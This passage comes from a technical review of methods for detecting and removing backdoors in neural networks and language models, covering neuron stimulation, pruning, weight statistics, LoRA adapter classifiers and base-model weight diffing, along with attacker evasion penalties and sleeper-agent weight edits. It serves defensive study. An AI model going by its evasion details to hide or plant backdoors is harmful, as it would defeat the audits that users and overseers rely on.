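Backdoors planted by fine-tuning can also depend on relatively few attention heads. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues disabled about 3% of a model's heads and reduced the attack success rate by over 90%. This is compatible with the small contributions in Gaperon-8B, where 3% of the 1,024 heads would be about 31. Yu and colleagues also combined the important heads' outputs into one vector. Adding this vector at a single point could activate the backdoor without the trigger, and a similar intervention could suppress the backdoor when the trigger was present.

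The location varies between models. In Lelle's malicious-prompt classifier, patching part of the feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers reduced the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%, while patching one part of the attention mechanism had little effect. All these studies started with a known trigger, since patching requires a run in which the backdoor is active. An auditor can therefore use patching only after finding a trigger that activates the backdoor.

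## Stimulating and pruning neurons

An auditor who has no trigger for activation patching can still intervene inside the network by forcing a neuron to become active or by deleting it. Both approaches build on a finding by Gu and colleagues that a few groups of neurons in their traffic-sign classifier became active only when the yellow sticker was present. Such neurons should be inactive on clean inputs and should have an unusually strong effect on the output when active, because the trigger has to override everything else in the picture.

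### Driving one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tests neurons one by one to find any that can force a particular label on every image. ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the technique of applying a current to brain tissue and observing the response. The auditor needs only the model and one clean image per class.

A class such as "car" normally corresponds to a limited region of a layer's possible activations. A planted trigger has to produce "car" from any image, so it adds a narrow ridge of high "car" output across the whole space. One image per class is therefore enough, because an auditor who starts from any clean image and varies the right neuron will cross that ridge. In the paper's illustration, raising the neuron's activation from 20, its value on a clean image, to about 70 makes the output for "car" climb from 0.1 to a sharp peak of 1.2.

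The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean images and record every activation.
2. Pick one neuron and hold the others in its layer at their recorded values. Set the neuron to a range of values and calculate the output for every class each time.
3. For each class, find how far the neuron can raise that class's output on each image from another class, and keep the smallest of these increases.
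4. Rank the neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest increase, and keep the top ten.
5. For each of the ten, construct a trigger that activates it, add the trigger to clean images and count how many change to the suspected target class.

Written out, the increase for class *t* is

*E*ₜ = min over *x* of [max over *v* of *Z*ₜ(*x*, *v*) − *Z*ₜ(*x*)],

where *x* is an image from another class, *Z*ₜ(*x*) the normal output for class *t*, and *Z*ₜ(*x*, *v*) the output when the neuron has the value *v*. Taking the minimum excludes neurons that affect only some images. Using the gap between two classes excludes neurons for a feature that several classes share.

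For the networks in the study, the graph of *Z*ₜ against *v* is a chain of straight segments, so a program can calculate it exactly. But the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and the exact calculation took hours on a complex model. ABS therefore samples values of *v* and adds more wherever three neighbouring points don't lie on a straight line. It also staggers the sampled values between classes, which makes it less likely to miss a narrow peak.

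The fifth step is needed because a neuron in a clean model can also raise one class strongly, for example by responding to wings. Such a neuron shares its inputs with many others, so no small patch can activate it alone. The search adjusts a mask and pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but minimises

*w*₁ × (change in the layer's other neurons) − *w*₂ × (activation of the chosen neuron) + *w*₃ × (mask size) − *w*₄ × (similarity to the original image),

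where *w*₁ to *w*₄ set the weight of each part. To reconstruct photographic filters, ABS replaces the mask and pattern with a simple transformation of each pixel and its surroundings.

### How well ABS worked

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. They trained most of the models themselves, using patches, faint patterns and two Instagram filters as triggers. The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 90% of test images for every combination of model and trigger except one, an object detector on which a trigger worked 77% of the time. In most groups of clean models, the best reconstructed "trigger" worked on 65% of images or fewer.

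The exceptions were two kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier, where the figure for clean models reached 80%. Some of the patches looked like antlers and made the classifiers label other images as deer, so they were natural backdoors. All the success rates for CIFAR-10 are multiples of 10%, which suggests that they come from about ten images. If so, the highest-scoring clean models and the lowest-scoring backdoored ones differed by only one image.

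The CIFAR-10 figures reported for ABS and Neural Cleanse aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 60% to 73% of models with patches or faint patterns when it had the full training set, and in 7% to 27% when it had one image per class. The corresponding figures for ABS, 98% to 100%, are the average success rates of its reconstructed triggers. ABS was clearly faster on models with many classes. It scanned a face-recognition model with 2,622 classes in about five hours, while Neural Cleanse hadn't finished after 96 hours.

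Liu, Lee and colleagues also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public repository. ABS found a patch that made one age classifier assign 88% of 1,000 test images to the group aged 25 to 32. The highest figure for the other 14 age classifiers was 57%. The researchers called the first model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", but could not find out whether anyone had tampered with it.

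ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. To test this, the researchers trained models with penalties that spread the backdoor over many neurons or made triggered activations resemble clean ones. ABS still detected all of these models, but it had to examine the top 40 neurons instead of the top ten, which also gives a clean model more chances to score highly. The researchers stopped strengthening the penalties once clean accuracy fell by more than 3%, so an attacker willing to lose more accuracy might evade detection. A backdoor that needs two neurons at once would require a much larger search, since a layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 500,000 pairs.

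### Deleting silent neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) delete neurons instead of stimulating them. The defender runs clean images through the network and averages each neuron's activation, where a "neuron" is a whole filter across all the positions at which the network applies it. The defender then deletes neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active, until accuracy has dropped by a set amount.

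Pruning the least active neurons at first changes neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activate them. Further pruning lowers the attack success rate while clean accuracy holds. When clean accuracy falls too, the defender stops.

When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 4%, pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger. The attack success rate fell from 77% to 13% for spoken digits with added noise, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs with a Post-it note. It dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were pruned. Most silent neurons are therefore idle, so silence alone is weak evidence that a neuron belongs to a backdoor.

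An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. Against such an attack on the face-recognition network, pruning reduced accuracy on clean images to below 23% before it stopped the backdoor. The researchers therefore fine-tune the network on clean images after pruning it. Fine-tuning alone doesn't change neurons that clean images never activate, but pruning removes them. The remaining neurons respond to clean images, so fine-tuning can change them.

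The table gives the attack success rates that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg measured.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Designed to survive pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | Designed to survive pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
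| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Designed to survive pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points with the combined method, and it rose for traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack was harder to remove partly because it had no target class, so any wrong label counted as a success.

### Deleting sensitive neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, rank neurons by how easily disturbing them makes the network fail. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1, choosing the factors that cause the most errors on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under disturbances of the same size. Most of the backdoored networks' errors were images classified as the target class, because the disturbance had partly activated the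 backdoor without the trigger.

Their pruning method gives each neuron a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 and minimises

α*L*(*m* · *w*, *b*) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of *L*((*m* + δ) · *w*, (1 + ξ) · *b*).

*L* is the classification error on clean images, *w* and *b* are the weights and biases, and δ and ξ are disturbances no larger than ε. The first term keeps the network accurate, while the second favours networks that stay accurate when disturbed. The coefficient α sets the balance between them. After the search, the defender deletes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2. The standard network in the tests has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the search can work with 500 clean images.

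The table compares the two pruning methods on CIFAR-10, with attack success rates from Wu and Wang. Both methods had the same 500 images.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Random pattern blended into the image | 100.0% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
| Different for each image, one target class | 98.5% | 20.7% | 0.9% |
| Different for each image, several target classes | 92.9% | 32.4% | 0.9% |
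| Clean-label patch | 99.9% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Clean-label stripes | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the newer method. For the blended pattern, the newer method removed 233 neurons, or about 5% of the network. It can search every layer, whereas fine-pruning is restricted to one. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In a small digit classifier, deleting two neurons from the second layer reduced attack success to 0.4%, while deleting 150 from a later layer left it at 4.4% and reduced accuracy much more.

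However, the result depends on settings that a defender can't check. Wu and Wang varied the size of the disturbance and the number of steps used to find it in tests against the blended pattern. The attack success rate after pruning ranged from 0.5% to 65%, while clean accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 94.3%. A defender without the trigger can measure only the clean accuracy, which looks acceptable in every case. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a model with a known backdoor.

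### Repairing a model and testing it

A buyer can prune a model as a precaution, without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. For this purpose, the method only has to remove any backdoor and preserve the model's normal abilities, and the experiments on image classifiers measured both.

Pruning can test for a backdoor if the payload disappears well before the model's other abilities do. But an auditor needs the trigger to see the payload disappear, and usually doesn't have it. On clean inputs, deleting the backdoor's neurons looks much the same as deleting idle ones. Pruning could still help an auditor who has found a candidate trigger by another method and wants to know whether its effect depends on a few neurons.

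Wu and Wang's disturbances come closer to a test that works without the trigger, because the errors they cause in a backdoored model concentrate on one class. But their main demonstration compares only one clean model with two backdoored ones, and the clean model's errors also favoured some classes. An auditor would need to know how unevenly clean models' errors are usually spread across classes.

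### Pruning language models

Hughes and colleagues used their ToxScreen models to test whether backdoors are more localised than general abilities. They removed 10%, 50% or 90% of a model's attention heads, feed-forward layers or individual weights. They then measured how often the payload appeared and how well the model did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads reduced the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of the feed-forward layers reduced it to 7%. MMLU scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, about three quarters of their original level. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these backdoors use a sparser part of the network than general knowledge does.

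The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because guessing on MMLU scores 0.25. Models with half of their attention heads removed kept slightly more than half of their general ability, measured above that chance score, and slightly less than half of the payload. The gap is clearer for feed-forward layers, where only a third of the payload remained. A damaged model may also fail to write a usable harmful answer even if its backdoor is intact.

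The backdoor that produces a very negative tone did not fade sooner than the MMLU score. With half of the heads or feed-forward layers removed, the backdoor's success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, and MMLU fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. Measured from the guessing level, both fell by a little over 40%. At 90% pruning, MMLU was no better than chance, but the backdoor's measured success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as the backdoor persisting and sometimes growing stronger. The language model judging the tone may instead have classed garbled text as negative. Testing the same models without the trigger would help distinguish the two explanations.

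These experiments removed components without first looking for the ones that carry the backdoor. Yu and colleagues, who knew the trigger, needed to disable only about 3% of attention heads to stop most attacks. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) aim for similar precision without knowing the trigger. Their method, DeCNIP, addresses backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests.

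They first examined how such backdoors work in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Inside the models, harmful prompts with a trigger came to resemble harmless ones. Altered versions of the triggers also worked. A trigger's position in the prompt had little effect, although moving one trigger from the start to the end reduced its success rate in Llama from 66% to 18%.

DeCNIP therefore searches for tokens that make the model treat a harmful prompt like a harmless one. It then finds and deletes the neurons most closely involved in this effect. On six open models, deleting 0.1% of the neurons lowered the attack success rate to less than 5% of its original value. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks, including conversation and programming.

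This is good evidence that DeCNIP works as a repair, but the tokens it finds may not be planted triggers. Searches for tokens that make a model comply often find general jailbreaks, as Hughes and colleagues saw. Deleting the neurons that a jailbreak relies on might also make a clean model safer, in which case a drop in harmful answers after pruning would not show that the model had a backdoor.

### Finding altered dormant neurons

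Attackers can also plant a backdoor by editing the weights, without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a threat in which edits to fewer than ten dormant neurons, which rarely activate in normal use, turn a capable AI agent into a sleeper agent. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can identify the anomalous weights by inspecting the model.

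*Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, reports a detection rate of 91.4% and a false positive rate of 9.7% for auditors without the original model. AI agents built the detectors. Because backdoored models are presumably rare, most alarms at that false positive rate would be false. Auditors could therefore use the detectors to choose models for closer inspection, but an alarm would not justify rejecting a model. The figures also apply only to this kind of edit. Fine-tuning can spread a backdoor over many more weights, which may make it look quite different.

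Fine-pruning would delete these neurons among the first, since they are nearly inactive on ordinary inputs. In a language model, however, a neuron that stays inactive on the auditor's prompts may be needed for a rare language or an unusual task. Deleting every inactive neuron could therefore do damage that the auditor's tests miss.

*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the originals. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while these backdoor edits make large changes to a few weight vectors. Without the original weights, an auditor has to judge whether a neuron's weights look unusual for that kind of model.

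## Classifying models by statistics of their weights

To decide whether a model's weights are unusual, an auditor needs a statistic to calculate from them and its normal range in clean models. In an image classifier, the final layer alone can provide such a statistic. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) averages the final-layer weights for each class and uses these averages to look for backdoors, without needing images or running the model.

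### The final-layer test

The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. It multiplies each row by the activations *a* from the layer before, and the class with the highest result wins. During training, each example changes the row for class *i* by

η(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)*a*,

where η is the step size, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the example's label is *i* and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the network currently gives to class *i*. The bracket is positive for examples labelled *i* and negative for all others. In most image classifiers, the activations in *a* are never negative, because the function before the last layer sets negative values to zero. Examples labelled *i* therefore push the weights in row *i* up, and all other examples push them down.

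In clean training, only images of stop signs increase the weights in the stop-sign row. A poisoned training set also contains triggered images from every class, labeled as the target class. A small trigger leaves most of an image's original features in place, so features from all the classes increase the weights in the target row, and its average weight ends up higher than that of the other rows.

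The test uses Dixon's Q, a statistic for finding a single outlier in a small sample. For the average weights of the rows, it is

*Q* = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

Suppose the largest average is 0.041, the next largest 0.012 and the smallest −0.009. Then *Q* = 0.029 / 0.050 = 0.58. This is above 0.38, a threshold that Fields and colleagues used on TrojAI models, so the test flags a backdoor, with the class averaging 0.041 as its target. An auditor without known models for setting a threshold can use published tables for *Q*, which give 0.468 for eight classes at 90% confidence.

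Fields and colleagues tested 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI image classifiers. At a threshold of 0.38, the test missed 2% of the models with patch triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It did worse on models whose trigger was a photographic filter. According to their results table, it missed 16.3% of these models at a false positive rate of 9%, and 4.7% at a false positive rate of 45%. Their text contradicts the table, giving a miss rate of 2% at the 9% false positive rate.

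The test also separated 40 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from 20 clean ones without error. It failed on an age classifier whose target row had an unusually low average before the attack. The attack raised that average, but not enough to make it an outlier. The derivation assumes a trigger that works on every class. A sticker that affects only stop signs would add features from one class to the target row and leave a weaker trace.

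An attacker who knows about the test can add a penalty during training that keeps the target row's average close to those of the other rows. This hid the outlier on traffic signs but lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. It also left many weights in the target row bunched at the same small negative value, which an auditor could look for.

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same signature in transformers that check code for defects or decide whether two pieces of code do the same job. Both tasks have two classes, which makes *Q* always 1, so they plotted the distribution of weights in each row instead. They found no shift towards higher weights in the target row, even when they froze the rest of the model and trained only the final layer. The backdoors in those partly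 frozen models still worked more than 60% of the time.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the backdoor over more weights and that their triggers, such as renamed variables, require smaller changes. The derivation may also not apply, because the final layer of a transformer classifier often receives both positive and negative activations. The backdoor may be no easier to detect in the rest of the network. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a review, describes another study that compared clean and poisoned versions of the code model CodeBERT layer by layer and found no significant differences in their attention weights and biases.

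### Learning the difference from many models

Researchers can train a classifier to find a signature instead of deriving one themselves. They collect many models known to be clean or backdoored, turn each model's weights into a list of numbers, and fit a classifier that predicts whether a new model is backdoored.

In TrojAI, a team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) used the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of each layer's weights, along with measures of the weight matrices' size and rank. No single statistic has to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, because a classifier can combine them. In TrojAI's image classifiers of September 2022, the average size of the weight matrices identified backdoored models no better than chance, although *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that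 one might expect a backdoored model to have larger weights, since it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of every matrix separately was right 64% of the time.

Huster and colleagues use the weights themselves, after up to three steps of preparation:

1. **Subtract a reference model.** If all the models come from the same base model, use their weight differences instead of the full weights.
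2. **Normalise.** Divide each block of weights, such as one layer's matrix, by its standard deviation, so that a model with larger changes overall doesn't stand out for that reason alone.
3. **Sort.** For models trained from scratch, arrange the weights in each block from smallest to largest.

The third step is needed because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change a network's outputs. One network may therefore detect a certain edge with its 12th neuron and another with its 340th, so comparing their weights position by position would be meaningless. After sorting, the first number is always the smallest weight in the block, the second is the next smallest, and so on. Fine-tuned models mostly keep their base model's neuron order, so sorting their weights discards useful information.

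The method then selects the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored models, and the 1,000 most informative weights within them. Logistic regression combines these into a score, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability.

Huster and colleagues tested the effect of sorting with networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which had different random initializations. For each task, they trained on 90% of the 250 labelled networks and tested on the rest, so their AUROCs are not official competition scores.

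| Task | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

On one group of fine-tuned TrojAI image classifiers, sorting had the opposite effect and reduced the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

They also trained the detector on clothing classifiers with one kind of trigger and tested it on classifiers with another. With sorting, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.00, so the detector had not merely learned to recognise one trigger. But the clean and backdoored networks were otherwise trained the same way, which an auditor of a downloaded model can't count on.

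### Classifying a model by its answers

Meta neural analysis, developed by Xu and colleagues, also trains a classifier on many models known to be clean or backdoored, but uses their outputs instead of their weights. It feeds a small set of chosen inputs, called queries, to each model and joins the outputs into one list of numbers. The classifier, itself a neural network, learns to predict from this list whether the model has a backdoor. Training also adjusts the queries to make clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart. An auditor can then test a new model with the same queries, without access to its weights.

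Meta neural analysis worked poorly on the networks of the Trojan Detection Challenge. Mazeika and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.634, far below the nearly perfect scores of the winning weight classifiers. In the contest on predicting target classes, it predicted the target class correctly for only 28.6% of the networks.

In another contest, competitors built backdoors meant to escape detection. The organisers scored each entry by the highest AUROC among three detectors, one of which was meta neural analysis. This score was 0.941 for ordinary backdoors and 0.493 for the best entry, on which none of the three detectors did better than guessing. For a final round, the organisers made 1,000 new networks with the runner-up's method. Meta neural analysis scored 0.498 on these, but two teams' detectors reached 1.00.

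### Weight analysis in TrojAI

TrojAI tested weight classifiers on a wider range of models. The next table lists AUROCs from two sources. Reese and colleagues report those for the ICSI team's statistics, and Huster and colleagues report those for their own unsorted method and for the best competing entry on the leaderboard.

| Round | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Linear weight classification | Best competing entry |
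|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11. Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12. Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13. Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14. Game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15. Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16. Game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17. Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18. Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

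These detectors are fast once trained. The ICSI team's software took less than 50 minutes to score all the models in every round except round 13, where it computed many more features and took 34 hours.

Linear weight classification failed in round 13, where the hidden test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The one entry that did well used trigger inversion, which relies less on test models resembling the training models. Detectors trained on example models may merely fit their benchmark, a concern that applies more widely to methods developed on image classifiers.

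Linear weight classification also generally needed about 50 models of the same architecture for training. A round on language tasks provided only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the resulting classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added models from the test set to the training data, the average AUROC on the remaining models was still only 0.77.

When the ICSI team held the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor in a large model can be spread over more weights, so many small changes can add up to a strong effect.

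A backdoor can require smaller weight changes in a larger network, because its trigger can switch on more activations. Suppose a trigger switches on *n* activations, each with a value of 1, and together they must add 10 to the input of a neuron in the next layer. If training spreads the change evenly, each weight changes by 10/*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 activations but only 0.001 for 10,000. The overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squares) falls from 1 to 0.1, although the neuron's response to the trigger is the same.

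Spare capacity may matter more for detection than size. A small network trained on a hard task uses most of its weights for that task, so a backdoor has to disturb them. A large network trained on an easy task has many weights it hardly needs, and a backdoor's changes to these look like ordinary variation. In the language round, Huster and colleagues had more trouble with RoBERTa on question answering than with the less complex ELECTRA and DistilBERT, which fits this explanation.

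However, the evidence doesn't isolate size as the cause. Larger models produce more features, so a classifier must train on more models to avoid fitting noise, and backdoors may show up more clearly in some architectures than in others. Reese and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their weight-analysis results also include no round on large language models, so the claim that the signal fades at that scale is partly an extrapolation.

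### Classifying LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters look like a better target, because they contain only the changes made by fine-tuning. For each weight matrix it modifies, an adapter stores two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product Δ*W* = *BA* is the change to that matrix. The number of rows in *A*, called the rank, is often 16 or less. Δ*W* has at most that many non-zero singular values, each of which measures how strongly Δ*W* acts along one direction.

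Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple link between trigger and output, so one or a few directions should dominate Δ*W*. They examine the four attention matrices in a single layer and calculate five numbers for each:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of Δ*W*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
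- the share of the largest singular value, σ₁ / Σσⱼ
- the spectral entropy, −Σπⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is the share of the *j*-th singular value
- the kurtosis of the entries of Δ*W*, which is high when a few entries are extreme

If 16 singular values are equal, each has a 0.06 share of their sum, and the entropy of the shares is 2.77. If one is ten times as large as each of the others, its share is 0.40 and the entropy falls to 2.30.

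Logistic regression uses the 20 numbers to classify an adapter as clean or backdoored. Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, each on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. The poisoning rates were between 1% and 5%. All three detectors classified 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters without error.

The test was fairly narrow. The new backdoored adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the attacker did not try to avoid detection. There were no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. As Khilar points out, methods of this kind need a labelled collection of adapters for calibration and return only a label, whereas some methods that compare a suspect model with its base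 model can identify part of the trigger. PEFTGuard, an earlier detector by Sun and colleagues, also trains a classifier on adapter weights.

Lelle tried simpler statistics on the malicious-prompt classifiers with the "RFC 8472" trigger. The best one for the base model with 1.5 billion parameters compares all 196 matrices in an adapter. For each matrix it calculates

‖*BA*‖ / √(*d*_in × *d*_out),

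where ‖*BA*‖ is the overall size of the change and *d*_in and *d*_out are the matrix's dimensions. It then takes the standard deviation of these 196 values. On 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters the AUROC was 1.00, although the margin was thin. The highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned one 1.062 × 10⁻⁴.

The statistic may be detecting something other than a working backdoor. Lelle also trained adapters on 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, too few for the trigger to work more than 2% of the time. All three still scored above every clean adapter. Adapters trained on a few unusual but harmless examples might also score high, but Lelle did not test this.

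The AUROC of the same statistic fell to 0.65 on 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters for a base model with 7 billion parameters. None of the other 18 statistics had an AUROC above 0.70. Three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples responded to the trigger 96% of the time, yet their average value of the statistic was the same as that of the clean adapters, 6.13 × 10⁻⁵. The result therefore can't be explained by the weak backdoors in some of the poisoned adapters.

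Lelle traces the decline to the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In the smaller model, poisoning shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations, measured among clean adapters. In the larger model, it shifted the statistic by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, because poisoning changed the weights less and the seed changed them more. The larger model was also easier to attack. In the smaller one, 15 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of only 31%.

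Lelle's results and those of Merenciano and colleagues don't reveal a common signature. Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the change was the least useful of their five kinds of feature, and that the most useful ones measured concentration or extreme entries. In Lelle's smaller model, measures of size worked best and several measures of concentration performed close to chance. The choice of clean adapters may explain part of the difference. Lelle's all learned the same task, while those of Merenciano and colleagues came from eight datasets, which probably made the size of the changes vary for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

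Thresholds don't carry over between adapters either. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, but calibrating for it requires adapters of the same rank and base model that are already known to be clean or poisoned. The statistic that worked best on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B, while four others reached 1.00. Some of the perfect scores could be luck, because the test used only three clean and three poisoned adapters, and an uninformative statistic would separate groups that small perfectly about one time in ten.

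## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

The classifiers trained on labelled models learn what normal weights look like from many examples. An auditor who has the base model can instead subtract its weights from the suspect model's. This removes the structure that came from the base model's training, which accounts for most of the structure in a fine-tuned model's weights and has nothing to do with a backdoor.

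In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) measured how much access to the base model improves detection in five chat models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Their method finds the strongest directions in certain weight matrices and flags prompts that produce unusual activations along them. Using the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' weights, it flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in every model, with fewer than 2% false positives. Using the fine-tuned model's weights alone, it flagged all triggered prompts in two models but only 41%, 7% and 6% in the others, even at a false positive rate of about 10%.

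The weight difference still contains everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, and in a real model most of that is legitimate. Each method below therefore needs a way to separate the backdoor from the rest.

### Monitoring the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan use the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight difference into separate parts:

Δ*W* = *W*_suspect − *W*_base = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

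Each *v* is a pattern in the activations that enter the matrix, and the matching *u* is what the fine-tuned matrix adds to its output when that pattern occurs. The singular value σ scales this addition. If σ₁ is 5 and the incoming activations have a component of 2 along *v*₁, the fine-tuned matrix adds 10*u*₁ to the base matrix's output. A backdoor that always has the same internal effect should appear among the parts with the largest σ.

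The method applies this to the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. It keeps the top 20 vectors *u* from each matrix and uses them to monitor the model:

1. Run the suspect on a large set of ordinary conversations, 50,000 in the backdoor tests.
2. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the activations and each *u*.
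3. Record the lowest and highest value for each *u*.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside any of these ranges.

This method requires no examples of the trigger. If each vector's range is based on *n* − 1 ordinary inputs, the next ordinary input has a 1/*n* chance of falling below the range and a 1/*n* chance of falling above it, so the false positive rate with *t* vectors is at most about 2*t*/*n*. The measured rates in the backdoor tests were between 0.2% and 0.7%.

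Among LoRA models, the monitor flagged 97% to 100% of triggered prompts for four of the five kinds of backdoor. For the fifth, which has several alternative triggers, it flagged 27% of prompts, and 67% when it also monitored the answers. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect this is because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the ordinary conversations and widened the normal ranges. But when they retrained the model with strings like "BADMAGIC" as triggers, the monitor still flagged only 53% of prompts and 70% of answers, so common words explain only part of the failure. On fully fine-tuned models, the average detection rate was between 93% and 100%. On an earlier batch of these models, which a poor dataset had made somewhat incoherent, the average rates for prompts were between 38% and 82%, so the result also depends on how the test models were trained.

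The monitor scores inputs, so it can block an attack while the model is in use. To audit a model before it is used, Zhong and Raghunathan read the conversations at the two ends of each range. They ran a million conversations through three public chat models and found, for example, that 26 of the directions in Qwen 2.5 concerned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. When given suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies, compared with 26% and 6% for the others. This kind of audit would reveal a backdoor only if some of the conversations contained its trigger.

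### Ranking every token by the weight difference

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. If a fine-tune taught a model to watch for a certain token, the matrices that read this token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Khilar therefore measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary:

σₗ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*ₗ(*k*)‖ over the matrices that read the residual stream at layer *l*,

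where *x*ₗ(*k*) is what token *k* looks like when it reaches layer *l*. The auditor obtains *x*ₗ(*k*) by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". This takes less than 15 minutes for 50,000 tokens, and the results can serve for every later suspect. Here Δ*W* is the suspect's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same base model, which also removes some of the effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

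Ranking the tokens by σ fails because some tokens point in directions that any fine-tune of the base model changes strongly. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The remedy is to ask whether a token's value is high for this fine-tune in particular. Khilar takes five more clean fine-tunes, calculates σ for the difference between each of the ten possible pairs, and converts the suspect's values into standard scores:

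*z*ₗ(*k*) = (σₗ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*),

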